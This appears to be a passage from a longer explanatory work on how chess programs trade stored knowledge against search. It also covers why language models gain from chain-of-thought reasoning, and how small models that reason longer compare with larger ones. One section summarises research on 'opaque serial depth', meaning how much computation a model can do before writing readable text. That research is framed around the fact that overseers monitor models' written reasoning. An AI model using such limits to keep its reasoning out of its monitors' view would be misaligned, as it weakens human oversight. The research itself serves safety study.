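Chess programs combine stored answers, trained judgement and search.

The stored answers are *endgame tables*, which give the correct result for every chess position with only a few pieces left. To build one, a computer starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. Positions that it can't mark either way are draws. The widely used Syzygy tables take about 1 gigabyte for up to five pieces, another 150 gigabytes for six and another 18,000 for seven. Each extra piece multiplies the size by more than a hundred, and a game starts with 32. Where the tables apply, though, no search during a game can match them, because some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves.

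Trained judgement comes from a neural network, which takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. Search then tests these estimates. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that rates a move highly because it wins a pawn. The search follows the move, finds a dangerous reply and shifts to a safer move. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program does this hundreds or thousands of times per move. Each time, it follows promising moves to a new position, uses the network to evaluate that position and updates its estimates for all the moves that led there.

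Programs combine judgement and search in different proportions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined over 100 million positions a second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are among today's best engines. Stockfish uses a small network built for speed, while Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. A 200-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half. Ratings from different groups of opponents aren't comparable, so each comparison below uses ratings from a single group.

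### Training against search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones chose it because the board can be any size, and used every size from 3×3 to 9×9. About 200 networks of different sizes learned by playing against themselves, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots then played 1,024 games. The best also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

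Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 rating points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Those games all used a search of 64 positions per move. For the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much training compute, a program could reach the same rating using about a fifteenth of the search compute. At this rate, about 200 times as much training compute would make up for cutting the search from 512 positions to 1.

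Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. Search therefore takes little compute for a single move, but a program repeats it at every move and trains only once. If training takes 1 unit of compute, ten times as much training takes 9 more units and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search. The extra training reduces total compute if the program would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 units on search over all its games.

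Jones used the extra training compute for both bigger networks and longer training, so the result doesn't show how much a larger long-term store helps on its own. The rate may also differ between games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings rise steadily with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago too. However, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and chess, fall well below the curve fitted to those two games. Either the curve doesn't apply to larger games, or DeepMind should have trained much larger networks.

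### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a neural network can play chess without looking ahead. They had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position from ten million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

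The network can't be a lookup table, because nearly every game soon reaches positions absent from its training data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only about 1% of the starting positions were in that data. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues called the 2895 rating grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think that claim goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings are much higher than those from over-the-board tournaments and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

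The network had three weaknesses, and more search would not have fixed all of them:

- It couldn't avoid draws by repetition, because its input showed the current position and not the earlier ones. It lacked information that any search would also need.
- It sometimes dithered in won positions. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so it might start a mate in five when it had a mate in three, and then switch to another plan. This is a fault in how it represented positions.
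- It made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may have punished more than people did. Looking a few moves ahead is the usual remedy for these.

Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed the dithering by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves.

The tournament also shows how much search adds to a network. AlphaZero's network rated 1777 when it played its top-ranked move without searching, and 2470 with 400 rounds of search. Leela's rating rose from 2292 to 2858.

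### Better networks since 2024

Later networks that play without search are stronger and use much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and can adjust how strongly squares affect one another to suit the position. The two ends of a long diagonal, for example, are far apart on the board, but a bishop can travel between them in one move. The network was rated 2374 in the paper's tournament and used 7.6 billion operations per move, while the DeepMind network was rated 2299 and used 427 billion.

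Most of this 56-fold saving arises because the new network runs once to choose a move, while DeepMind's runs once for each legal move, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 times. A controlled comparison better shows what the representation contributes. A small network using it matched one with a standard position encoding, with about 60% of the weights and computation. A better representation can therefore reduce both the storage and the computation a network needs.

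Better judgement also helps programs that search. Monroe and colleagues' network added over 100 rating points to the full Leela engine, which later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a similar network by having it play against itself without search. Its success on puzzles with a checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at them but lost about 260 rating points in games. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is a trick to find, but most positions in a game don't contain one.

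They also found that when the original network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. Even a short search might correct many of these mistakes. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which describes a network trained to look ahead internally, notes that methods with some look-ahead still beat networks that output a move without looking ahead.

### A small network with a lot of search

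The closest recent counterpart to Jones's measurement is Braun's. Braun trained a chess network with only 6.3 million weights in two and a half days, on rented computers that cost $43. It then played Stockfish with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

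With enough search, a tiny network becomes an extremely strong player in under five seconds a move, but each tenfold increase in search adds less strength than the one before. The smaller gains may come partly from running searches in parallel, 4 at a time in the 10,000 row and 16 in the last row. Parallel searches can't use one another's results, so the program may choose worse lines to explore than it would by searching one at a time.

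Braun also measured how much extra search makes up for a smaller network. A network 13 times smaller than its teacher trailed it by 291 points when both made 64 searches per move. The small network drew level when it made 850 searches, about 13 times as many, so on this measure search had to increase in proportion to the reduction in network size. However, in the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network could complete only 186, because a program also has to keep track of the board and the search tree, and it was still 166 points behind.

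Search also became a poorer substitute for good judgement as searches got longer. Another small network trailed its teacher by 176 points with 25 searches each and by 258 with 250 each. Good judgement seems to matter more with more search because it directs the search.

### Why the exchange rate has limits

Storage and search can't trade off at a single rate over the whole range from pure storage to pure search. In Jones's experiment, once the program was looking at only one position, more training could not reduce search any further, and neither training nor search could improve on perfect play. Within these limits, adding search to a given network improved its play a lot at first, but then its performance levelled off.

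In principle, a program could play chess perfectly by search alone, because the number of possible games is finite. It could try every continuation without any judgement, storing little more than the line it was checking. But with 30 legal moves per turn, a game of 40 moves by each side has about 10^118 continuations. Searching 30 times as many positions would let the program see only one turn further, unless it could skip some of them.

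Judgement can also recognise things that search can't reach in time. In a *fortress*, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Searching further finds only more moves that change nothing, and the stronger side still has more pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that found the only move leading to a fortress and correctly judged the position a draw.

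### Why games suit search

Search works unusually well in board games because the rules are exact. A program can compute exactly what the board would look like after a sequence of forty moves. If it had to predict each step from an imperfect model and was right 98% of the time, it would get a forty-step sequence entirely right only about 45% of the time. Extra search would then cover many situations that could never happen.

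A game also has a clear winner, so the program can reliably judge its own attempts. One of Braun's earlier training runs shows what can go wrong without this. To save computation, the program searched less in long endgames, left many of these positions out of the training data and stopped games that ran too long, using the estimate from a shallow search as the result. The network got little practice at turning winning positions into wins, so more games ran too long and more of the results in the training data were unreliable. At the worst point, about 30% of games were stopped this way. The network recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions, fully searched each unfinished game and changed several other settings.

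Few problems outside games and formal mathematics have both exact rules and a reliable test of success that takes little compute. Language models can also trade size against computing time per answer, but on many tasks they have to estimate their own progress without exact rules or such a test.

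## Why a network of fixed depth needs to write out its steps

A chess program can search longer in a hard position, but a neural network that picks a move without search does the same amount of computation every time. A language model has the same limitation when it has to answer immediately. It can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and reading them back. Theorems and experiments explain much of why this works.

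### Many tokens at once, few layers in a row

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer updates every token's list by adding information from other tokens and then passing the result through a small network. A layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a network with 64 layers makes 640,000 updates to a text of 10,000 tokens in only 64 serial rounds.

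After the last layer, the network outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. If the network answers at once, the first token of its answer can depend on only 64 rounds of computation. If it writes out its reasoning first, a result that took 64 rounds becomes part of the input for another 64.

A network of fixed depth stops after its last layer, so it can't run for longer. A chip that is twice as fast produces the same answer in half the time. Unless there is a deadline, speed therefore can't limit what a model can answer in a single pass.

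### Circuit depth and TC0

Computer scientists describe this limit in terms of circuits. A circuit's *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With one processor for each gate, the depth determines how long the calculation takes, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

*TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and besides AND, OR and NOT there are majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Multiplying and dividing long numbers are in TC0. Without majority gates, the class is AC0, which is smaller and doesn't include finding the parity of a long string of bits.

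In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer can solve only AC0 problems if it has a fixed number of layers, writes out no steps, and rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. If the number of digits can grow slowly with the length of the input, the limit is TC0.

Some tasks that look serial, such as multi-digit addition, are within these limits. People add from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. In 4,738 + 2,265, the thousands column receives a carry because the units add up to 13 and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9. A circuit can check all such combinations for every column at once, so addition is in AC0. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) wrongly lists it among the things that a transformer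 of fixed depth can't compute.

The survey's other two barriers, exactness and bandwidth, may better explain why trained models have made mistakes when adding numbers. Exactness is a barrier because networks learn smooth approximations, while the digits of a sum can change abruptly. For example, 4,738 + 2,261 is 6,999, and adding one more changes all four digits. Bandwidth is the amount of information that tokens can pass to one another in each layer.

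### A thousand shuffles of five cups

Suppose there is a ball under one of five cups and someone shuffles the cups 1,024 times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through each shuffle in turn. This takes 1,024 serial steps, because each step depends on where the last one left the ball.

A parallel machine can instead combine the shuffles in pairs. If the first shuffle moves the second cup to fifth place, and the next moves the fifth cup to first place, together they move the second cup to first place. The machine can combine all 512 pairs at the same time, then the 256 pairs of results, and so on, so it needs only ten rounds. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cups, so a table for combining two shuffles has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. As with Levesque's addition tables, larger groups save rounds but need a much larger table:

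| Shuffles combined at once | Rounds | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 5 | 207 million |
| 32 | 2 | 3 × 10^66 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10^2129 |

With a fixed number of rounds, this method needs larger and larger groups as the number of shuffles grows. There could be a better method, but most computer scientists doubt it. David Barrington showed in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 contained the five-cup problem, it would therefore contain all of NC1. The usual conjecture is that TC0 doesn't contain all of NC1, and the claim that fixed-depth transformers can't solve the five-cup problem for every number of shuffles depends on that conjecture.

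### What written steps add

A model that writes down where the ball is after each shuffle can work out the next position from just the last one and the next shuffle. With 5 positions and 120 possible shuffles, each step has 5 × 120 = 600 possible cases, however many shuffles there are in total.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any circuit with *T* gates, there is a transformer with a fixed number of layers that can reproduce it by writing *T* steps. In each step, the transformer reads the two earlier results that the next gate needs, computes that gate's output and writes it down. Once a result is in the text, the first layer can use it, so the depth of the circuit no longer matters.

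The theorem has three conditions:

- *T* can't grow faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The list of numbers for each token has to get slightly longer as the input does, in proportion to its logarithm.
- There may be a different network for each input length.

The proof puts the circuit's wiring into the codes that mark each token's position. Whoever builds the network therefore has to know the right circuit already, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find it.

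Very short chains of thought don't help in this sense. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once and keep the consistent one. Ten written bits, for example, have only 1,024 possible values.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects and on three other tasks. Some networks learned to write out the partial results. Others learned to predict the same partial results but couldn't use them as input, which controls for the extra information that worked steps provide in training. Only the networks that wrote out their steps did well on the shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Shallow networks could add numbers and take the remainder after division by 7, a task in TC0, without written steps when the inputs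 were of moderate length.

These tests were easier than real use in one way, because the experimenters supplied the correct earlier steps and checked whether the network predicted each next one. A model working alone has to continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes.

### When extra layers are cheaper than written steps

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which each step points to the next. Given a string of letters, the model starts at the last letter, finds its previous occurrence and moves to the letter just after that. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so one hop leads to that *b*. The *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so two hops lead to *c*.

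A transformer can follow *k* hops with about log *k* + 2 layers, where the logarithm is to base 2 and rounded down, although the task seems to take *k* serial steps. Each position first finds where one hop leads. In the next layer, it looks up where its destination's hop leads, which gives two hops, and each further layer doubles the number. A thousand hops take 11 layers, whereas a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least a thousand steps unless it is extremely wide.

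Sanford and colleagues found that networks can learn this doubling method through training. Four-layer networks learned up to about 4 hops, five-layer networks 8 and six-layer networks 16, and their internal activity resembled the method. The comparison with written steps covers only one-layer transformers, so a deeper model might need far fewer than *k* steps. The claim that *k* hops need about log *k* layers also depends on an unproved conjecture.

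Doubling saves serial steps by doing more total work. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it updates every position in every layer, although the final answer depends on only one chain.

By the same formula, 21 layers would be enough to follow a chain of a million hops. Large language models have more layers than that, so if they lose track of a long chain, the number of layers is probably not the reason. They may never have learned the doubling method, or may not carry it out accurately enough. The number of layers is a more serious limit on problems that nobody knows how to shorten by doubling, such as the harder cellular automata.

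### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains of thought and take a majority vote on the answer, instead of writing one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a route-finding problem. The model receives a list of connections between places, a starting point and two destinations, and has to identify the only destination that can be reached from the start.

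They proved that a transformer can solve every problem of this kind with one chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of places. With chains of fixed length, even a very large number of them does hardly better than a coin toss. This is because a transformer with such a chain is equivalent to a TC0 circuit, and so are many copies of it side by side. Counting their votes takes one more majority gate, so the whole system is still in TC0. The result assumes that TC0 doesn't contain every problem that a machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

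Mirtaheri and colleagues got a stronger result for a simplified explorer that can only move on from places it has already found. On their map, each junction is connected to the next by a short path and a path twice as long, which look the same at the start. An explorer with just enough steps for the shortest route must choose the short path at every junction. With 20 junctions and at best an even chance at each, it succeeds at most about once in a million attempts. If it has slightly more than twice as many steps as the shortest route needs, it almost always succeeds. With slightly less than one and a half times as many, it does little better than guessing, and the number of attempts needed to make up for this grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

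Unlike this explorer, transformers can use doubling to jump ahead. But in experiments, a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. Over part of the range of chain lengths, shortening the chains slightly made the models need many more chains.

The short chains fail partly because they can't use one another's results. Sanford and colleagues showed that a transformer can solve route-finding problems like this with relatively few layers, because its tokens exchange information after every round. The separate chains resemble the team of parity learners that can't broadcast enough to one another. However, a token late in a long chain takes more computation than one in a short chain, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

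### How much a model can compute before it writes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a readable record, because people who monitor AI systems often rely on the systems' written reasoning. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two points that a person can read, such as two written tokens. They exclude circuits with an enormous number of gates, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any calculation and make it count as shallow.

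For example, a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output takes nine steps. The first layer takes two: a multiplication and a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second takes four, because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two rounds of adding in pairs. The output takes three.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper limits of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model can store about 27 times as much in its weights, but its serial depth is only 2.6 times as great. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the larger model's limit, while writing a thousand tokens would allow a chain of up to 11.7 million steps. A trained model may use far fewer steps than its architecture allows.

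A model with a larger long-term store can have less depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied an automatic version of the method to a mixture-of-experts model, a type of network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters and a depth of 4,096. The same automatic method gave a depth of 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### Where written steps help and where they hurt

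In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, once with instructions to answer directly and once with up to 2,048 tokens for written reasoning. On two sets of mathematics problems, written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On general-knowledge and science questions, which mostly require recalling a fact, the gain was 0 to 5 points.

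The results for the largest model on school word problems show how the number of calculations matters:

| Calculations needed | Number of problems | Correct, direct answer | Correct, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7% | 93% |

Models might have memorised some of these problems, so Kurtulush also used versions with different names and numbers. Written steps still raised scores by 60 to 65 points.

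Writing out steps didn't reduce accuracy on the easy questions, though Kurtulush had predicted it would. The only clear harm was in programming, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74% to 46%. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 62% to 85% on the same tasks. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. The direct answers in this test could be 256 tokens long, so the test compared writing a program immediately with explaining it first.

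The models were older and fairly small, and the experiment doesn't test the theorems directly. It was inspired by a 2024 theorem that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but Kurtulush calculates that for the smallest model, this theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens.

Kurtulush also points out that writing out steps lets a model both carry out more serial computation and store intermediate results outside the network. If the model solves a problem only when it can write, this doesn't show whether it lacked computation or memory. A faster chip would let it write more tokens before a deadline, but each extra token would also add to its external memory. So the usual test of running the system for longer with everything else fixed isn't possible here.

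### Extra tokens with nothing written on them

One way to separate these effects is to give a model extra tokens that contain no results. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, and it solved 45% of them. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, accuracy rose to 51%, and meaningless Latin text worked equally well. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it solved 91%.

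The filler adds parallel width by giving each layer more tokens to work on, but it adds no layers and provides no written results to read back. Width alone therefore provided about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. The rest required more serial steps, external memory or both. On generated arithmetic problems, however, filler reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%.

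Theoretical results are similar. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports that William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that blank tokens don't let a transformer of fixed depth solve problems outside TC0, as long as the number of blank tokens grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If the number of layers a transformer runs through also grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve every problem in the next class up, including the five-cup problem.

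### Using the same layers again

*Looped* transformers run the same layers several times before they output a token, which adds serial steps without adding text or parameters. Le and colleagues describe a construction by Saunshi and colleagues that solves the five-cup problem for 1,024 shuffles by running a single layer ten times. The layer has about 14,400 units, one for each way of combining two shuffles.

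A looped network still needs somewhere to store the results of its loops. Another construction reproduces *m* written steps in *m* loops, but it also uses *m* blank tokens and longer lists of numbers. Le and colleagues point out that the extra depth alone can't explain this result.

More loops help up to a point. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, scored 58.5% on a test of everyday reasoning with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Going from 16 to 32 loops nearly halved the tokens it produced per second. Released looped language models have only 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), so it isn't clear how much loops would help the largest models.

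In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models to compare running the same layers again with adding new ones, judging each model by how well it predicted text. Running a block of layers *r* times helped about as much as having *r*^0.46 different blocks, so four loops were worth about 1.9 blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops matched a model without loops that had 580 million parameters, but took as much compute to train as one without loops that had a billion.

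The rate depends on how much information passes from one loop to the next. When Schwethelm and colleagues added parallel channels between the loops, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.65, and four loops were then equivalent to about 2.5 blocks. Some of the original shortfall may therefore have come from limited working memory.

How well repeated layers substitute for new ones also depends on the task. Saunshi and colleagues compared a model that runs 12 layers twice with one that has 24 different layers. The looped model was worse at predicting text but scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, while the 24-layer model scored 29.3%. Schwethelm and colleagues report that, with the same training compute, looped models generally do worse on tests of factual knowledge but about as well or better on reasoning. This fits the idea that loops provide more serial steps but no extra room for facts.

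## Small language models that think longer against larger ones

A developer who wants better answers from a language model can train a larger one or have a smaller one write for longer. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the trained weights that make up its long-term store. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model does to answer a question. This grows with the model's size and the number of tokens it reads and writes.

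### What a token costs

By the usual estimate, a language model uses two operations per parameter for each token it writes, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion parameters then uses 140 billion operations per token, and one with 7 billion uses 14 billion. The large model uses 420 trillion operations to write 3,000 tokens, and the small one can write 30,000 tokens with the same number of operations.

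Assuming that every token takes the same compute slightly overstates how much the small model can write, because later tokens take more than earlier ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for this that grows with the length of the text. With the layer sizes of Meta's Llama models, a 7-billion-parameter model's 27,000th token takes about twice as much compute as its first. With the compute the large model uses for 3,000 tokens, the small one can then write about 22,000, or seven times as many instead of ten.

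Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison between small and large models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It has a larger long-term store than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model but does less computation per token.

Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, measured how quickly models write tokens on a small computer built for robots. A 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.024 seconds per token. A 14-billion-parameter model, with about nine times the parameters, took 0.187 seconds, nearly eight times as long. On that device, a small model and a large one therefore take roughly the same time if they use the same total computation. In a data centre, the large model may finish first, because many chips can share its work on each token.

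Working on many answers in parallel can shorten the total time even though each answer is produced more slowly. The same device took 73 minutes to work through a mathematics contest one problem at a time. It took under seven minutes when it handled 30 answers at once, although it produced each one at only about half the speed.

### How far small models catch up

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra test-time compute could let a small model beat one 14 times its size at equal cost, on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. Much smaller models than theirs now write long chains of reasoning. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models on five sets of problems. Some of their results for two mathematics contests (AIME and HMMT) and a graduate-level science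 test (GPQA Diamond) are:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 27% | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen3, standard | 4 billion | 50% | 33% | 52% |
| Qwen3, long reasoning | 4 billion | 77% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3, standard | 30 billion, about 3 billion per token | 53% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3, long reasoning | 30 billion, about 3 billion per token | 83% | 73% | 72% |

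Prucs and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can match models with over 30 billion by reasoning for longer, often at a lower total cost. Their only model with 1 billion parameters solved none of the contest problems. The most striking gap, between the small reasoning model and Gemma, is partly due to differences in training, since even the standard 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Gemma on all three tests.

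The four Qwen rows make a fairer comparison. With long reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the standard 30-billion-parameter one on both contests and matched it in science, so here longer thinking made up for a much smaller store. But when both reasoned at length, the larger model led by 7 and 17 points on the contests and by 9 in science. The larger model does no more computation per token than the small one, so its larger store probably accounts for much of its lead. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a 7-point lead is two problems.

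These results don't give an exchange rate like the one Jones measured for Hex, because the models differ in training as well as size, and scores depend on how researchers run the test. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME in this study, but its developer had reported 76%.

Specialised training can greatly improve a very small model's performance. Kubwimana and Huang cite DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, which scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40% for OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o1-preview.

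*Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) found that a large model giving a short response could do about as well as a small one that reasoned first. In another test, the large model read the small model's reasoning before answering. This text served as external memory and improved the large model's answers without requiring it to write the reasoning itself.

### Where more tokens stop helping

The most direct test keeps the weights fixed and changes only how long the model thinks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, has three settings for this, and Prucs and colleagues tested all of them:

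| Reasoning effort | School word problems (GSM8K) | Harder school mathematics (MATH-500) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 90% | 55% | 43% |
| Medium | 93% | 96% | 69% | 57% |
| High | 93% | 95% | 71% | 80% |

Thinking time hardly limited the model on the word problems, even at the lowest setting. On the science questions, most of the gain came from moving to the medium setting. On the contest, the model was still improving at the highest setting, so thinking time still limited it there.

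Prucs and colleagues also found that 97% of the models they evaluated used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because models take longer on hard problems and also get them wrong more often. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) partly avoided this problem by looking only at questions on which a model had made both short and long attempts. It covered eight open models, each with at least 32 billion parameters. On hard questions, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long attempts and 22% of its short ones. DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times as large, was right in 48% of its long attempts and 61% of its short ones.

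Size therefore doesn't explain which models benefit from writing more. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' reinforcement learning methods, some of which favour certain answer lengths. But the researchers didn't set the length of each attempt, so some attempts may be longer because the model made an early mistake and then tried to correct it.

A model can make many attempts at a problem instead of writing more in one attempt. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) released 1.4 million attempts by open models. In one part of the study, 20 model configurations each made 80 attempts per problem on 120 contest problems. The median configuration was right on 56% of single attempts, and it solved 82% of the problems at least once in 80 attempts.

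That gain is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. The group's most accurate model on a single attempt was right 76% of the time, and at least one of its 80 attempts was right on 92% of the problems. Choosing its most common answer raised accuracy only to 78%, and choosing the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average lowered it to 66%. A developer could get nearly the whole gain on proofs that a computer can check or programs with good tests.

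More attempts also can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Hariri and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 3,600 multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, with 80 attempts at each. It never chose the right answer on 650 of them. Most of the questions have about ten options, so someone guessing at random would almost certainly have been right at least once in 80 tries.

Many short attempts solved fewer problems than longer ones did, as one would expect from the theorems on chain of thought. When gpt-oss-20b made 80 low-effort attempts at each of 186 newer contest problems, it got at least one right answer on 73% of them. With medium effort the figure was 92%, and with high effort 94%. About a sixth of the high-effort attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, so some might have succeeded with more tokens.

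### Facts that are missing and facts that are hard to recall

Small models do much worse when the questions need broad factual knowledge. Kubwimana and Huang tested models on 150 questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers school and university subjects. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model took 45 seconds per question and got 38% right, while a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly took 0.6 seconds and got 61% right.

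Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts, such as biographies, and estimated in 2024 that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. By these estimates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold 3 to 5 billion bits and a 14-billion-parameter model 28 to 50 billion.

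If a model hasn't stored a fact, and the fact doesn't follow from anything it has stored, more thinking can't supply it. A model that has learnt nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right day, however long it reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) argues more generally that computation by a fixed model can't add information about an arbitrary fact beyond what the model already contains.

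However, a model may store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished this failure from not having stored the fact at all, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to supply the missing detail. They then asked about the fact in other ways. For example, a model might complete a sentence about where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

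By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Storage was rarely the limit for these large models. It may matter more for facts that aren't in Wikipedia, since developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data.

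Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps a language model recall even a single fact. One is that it gives the model extra computation, as Greenblatt's filler text does. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model answered 26% of obscure questions correctly, compared with 21% when it answered directly. This benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

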